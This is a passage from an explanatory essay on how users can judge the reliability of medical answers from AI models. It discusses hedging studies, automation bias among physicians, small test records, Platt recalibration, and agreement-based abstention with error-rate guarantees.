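| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with general hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |

First-person hedges raised overall accuracy by about nine percentage points, but people without AI still did best. The improvement from general hedges was not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues chose questions on which the AI did no better than a coin toss, so the study doesn't show that a more accurate assistant would have lowered its users' accuracy.

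The researchers assigned the hedges at random, regardless of whether an answer was right, so the hedges carried no information about correctness. They still helped, and they seem to have done so by making people check. In the first-person group, 34% reported searching the internet when an answer had a hedge and 23% when it did not. A search can correct a wrong answer and will usually confirm a right one, which would explain why the hedges helped with wrong answers and did little harm with right ones. The group was also better at catching wrong answers without a hedge (43.6%) than people who never saw a hedge (33.0%), so the hedges apparently made people doubt the whole system, which was useful here because the system was unreliable.

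People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again, rating their willingness 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 for those who saw none. A company that wants people to keep using its assistant may therefore have a reason to avoid such wording.

Medical training doesn't remove the tendency to follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the physicians had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

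Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the physicians' first-choice diagnosis, the difference was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. Three of the six cases had no errors, so if the harm was confined to the other three, it came to about 28 points per flawed case. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians would have done better alone. It also didn't vary how confident the advice sounded, so it can't show how much of the harm came from confident wording.

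### Knowing the field and the model

Avnat and colleagues found no significant link between answer rate and accuracy across disciplines, and concluded that the trustworthiness of language models is questionable without prior knowledge of both the medical field and the model. If this means that users must know enough medicine to check the answer, the people who most need help can't meet the condition. But it could also mean that users need to know how accurate the model is in that field, and how its confidence differs between right and wrong answers there. Bayes' rule requires both, and someone without medical training could get them from a published test.

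The study's results support considering the model and the field together. Tumours were Claude 3's best discipline and GPT-4's worst, so a user who had concluded from Claude 3 that language models are strong on tumours would have been wrong about GPT-4.

In this test, the discipline of a question was a better guide to whether GPT-4's answer was right than GPT-4's confidence was. GPT-4 answered 53% of questions correctly on tumours and 60% on cardiovascular disorders, its best discipline, so the odds of a right answer were about 1.3 times as high for cardiovascular disorders. It was confident in 85% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones, so a confident answer multiplies the odds of being right by only 1.13. Neither helps much with an individual question, since even on cardiovascular disorders there is a 40% chance that the answer is wrong.

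How much a model's accuracy varies between fields also depends on the test. Avnat and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 17% to 75% across medical disciplines. They suggest that part of the difference arose because that study used five separate exams, which may have had different formats, while their own questions all used the same templates. Someone relying on a published figure for a field therefore needs to know what the questions were like.

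The conclusion doesn't follow from the missing correlation, though. Even if answer rate had tracked accuracy perfectly across disciplines, a user would still have needed to know the model's answer rate in each one, which nobody can see from one reply. Users need prior knowledge because what they can conclude from any evidence depends on what they already know, and that would remain true even if a model's confidence were much more informative.

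### A track record in the same field

The most direct way to get that knowledge is to test the model on questions with known answers. The questions must resemble those the user will ask, and the model, its settings and its sources of information must be the same as in later use. Someone must also know the answers, so a layperson will generally depend on tests that others have run.

Small tests reveal little. If a model gets all of *n* questions right, the highest error rate still compatible with that result at the 95% level is

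1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. Ten right answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of 26%, and it takes about 300 to bring the limit down to 1%. For a user who has checked a chatbot on a handful of questions, a perfect score is weak evidence.

Yet people may put a lot of weight on a short record. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The design can't separate the effect of the early record from that of the suggestion itself.

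A model's record of accuracy may also not apply to the user's question. Companies replace their models often, and a newer version may be better on average but worse on some kinds of question. The testers may also have given the model complete descriptions of patients, while real users leave out symptoms, so a good record on exam questions would not show how well the model answers them. Even a long, relevant record gives only an average. A user can learn from it how often the model is right in toxicology, but not whether a particular answer is right.

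### Recalibrating field by field

A test can also record the model's confidence and correct it. Platt scaling, for instance, replaces the original confidence score *s* with

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

The researcher chooses *a* and *b* so that the corrected figures best fit the known answers. In the toxicology example with 85% and 75%, a good correction would change every "highly confident" to 73% and everything else to 58%. The figures would then match how often the answers are right, but they would be too close together to be much help in choosing which answers to check.

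With a positive *a*, the correction keeps the order of answers within a field, and so the AUROC there. It can change the order across fields if each field has its own *a* and *b*. The invented model that was more confident in toxicology than in anatomy, despite knowing less of it, illustrates this:

| | Original 80% becomes | Original 60% becomes | Mean confidence, before → after | AUROC, before and after |
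|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 100% | 83% | 68% → 90% | 0.72 |
| Toxicology | 67% | 25% | 72% → 50% | 0.70 |

After the correction, mean confidence ranks the two fields correctly. The AUROC over both fields together rises from 0.62 to 0.82, but a toxicologist can't pick out wrong toxicology answers any better than before.

Rescaling a model's confidence does not improve how well it ranks correct answers above wrong ones. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) tested Kimi K2.6, an open model, on records of emergency admissions for four abdominal diseases. They measured its confidence as the probability that it would answer instead of asking for more information. Platt scaling improved the Brier score from 0.219 to 0.124 but left the AUROC, which measures this ranking, at 0.686. Training the model to predict its own success rate improved the Brier score to 0.105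 and raised the AUROC to 0.844. Improving the ranking therefore requires changing the model or using a different signal, such as token probability or sampling consistency.

The training used each case several times, with different parts of the record left out. This addresses a weakness of correcting confidence by field. Li and colleagues give the example of a patient who has been tired for two months and seems to lack iron, until further blood tests reveal coeliac disease. The tests raise the chance of a correct diagnosis without changing the field. A correction based on complete exam cases could therefore leave a model far too confident about the few lines a patient types into a chat. In these experiments, training on complete information alone gave worse results on every measure.

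Recalibrating a model's confidence requires questions with known answers in every field, and each field must be defined the same way in testing and in use. Most users could not do this themselves. A hospital could do it with its own cases, but would have to repeat the work when the model or the hospital's mix of patients changed.

### Agreement among models

Asking a second chatbot is much easier, and corresponds to checking which side more experts take. Its value depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Both are right 49% of the time, and they agree on a wrong answer 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3). When they agree, they are therefore right 94% of the time (49 ÷ 52).

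Now suppose that both models have learned the same false belief on 20% of questions, while each still gets 70% right and their other errors are independent. They agree on the right answer 61% of the time and on a wrong one 20% of the time, so an answer they agree on has only a 75% chance of being right. If the models always gave the same answer, it would have a 70% chance of being right, however many models the user asked. These figures are also illustrative, but shared false beliefs are a realistic worry because different companies train their models on much of the same text.

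Wang and colleagues measured shared errors among repeated answers from a single small model, where such errors should be especially common. The system draws eight answers to each question. If the answers differ, it retrieves medical documents and asks again, for up to eight rounds.

| Question set | Share unanimous in the first round | Share of those that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
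| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedQA, 100 of 746 unanimous answers were wrong, and vote counts could not distinguish them from the correct ones. On the expert questions, a unanimous answer was usually wrong. Agreement is therefore a poor substitute for knowing a model's accuracy on questions of that difficulty.

Final agreement barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones on MedQA (AUROC 0.51). This is unsurprising, since the system stops once all eight answers match and its later prompts push the model towards agreement. How the system reached agreement was more informative. Answers on which it agreed only in the fourth round were wrong 58% of the time.

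Wang and colleagues tested the unanimous answers by looking for documents that contradicted each one and asking the model again with what they found. Across three of the question sets, the majority answer changed in 14% to 27% of the cases where the original answer was wrong and 3% to 6% of those where it was right. The documents seem to have caused the changes, because telling the model to play devil's advocate without documents changed none of the 746 answers.

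This check is more useful for casting doubt on an answer than for confirming it. In a version with neutral instructions, the model changed 12.0% of its wrong answers on MedQA and 3.6% of its right ones. At those rates, about 34% of the answers that change were originally wrong. But about 12% of the answers that stay the same are also wrong, only slightly below the 13.4% error rate before the check.

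Wang and colleagues improved the check by counting how many of the eight answers changed and measuring whether the eight explanations supported one another. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.69 on the unanimous MedQA answers. The system abstains when this score is too low.

To set the cutoff, they used a method that limits the error rate. For each possible cutoff, they count the answers above it in a set of questions with known answers. If *n* answers are above the cutoff and *E* of them are wrong, the method calculates

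*p* = Pr[Binomial(*n*, α) ≤ *E*]

Here *p* is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were α, the highest rate the user will accept. The method certifies a cutoff only if *p* is very small. If α is 15%, a single cutoff could pass at the 5% level with 19 correct answers and no errors. If α is 1%, it would need 299 correct answers and no errors. Trying several cutoffs requires a stricter test, and so more questions.

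With an error limit of 15%, the system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions on average and got 9.0% of those wrong. If it had answered all of them, it would have got 13.4% wrong, which is already below the limit. Declining nearly half of the questions therefore reduced the error rate by about a third. With more MedQA questions for setting the cutoff, the system could answer 89% at the same limit. It could then also meet a 10% limit, but only by declining 78% of the unanimous questions.

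The guarantee holds only if later questions come from the same distribution as those used to set the cutoff. When Wang and colleagues combined questions from MedQA and MMLU-Pro, the method could not certify any cutoff. They tested only multiple-choice questions and three small models of similar size, so the method may work differently on free-text questions or with leading assistants.

Agreement between assistants from different companies could be better evidence than eight answers from one small model, because the assistants' errors may overlap less. Measuring how much better would again require questions with known answers, to count how often the assistants give the same wrong answer in the relevant field. Even without that count, a user who gets incompatible answers from two assistants knows that at least one is wrong and that the question needs checking, however confident both sound.
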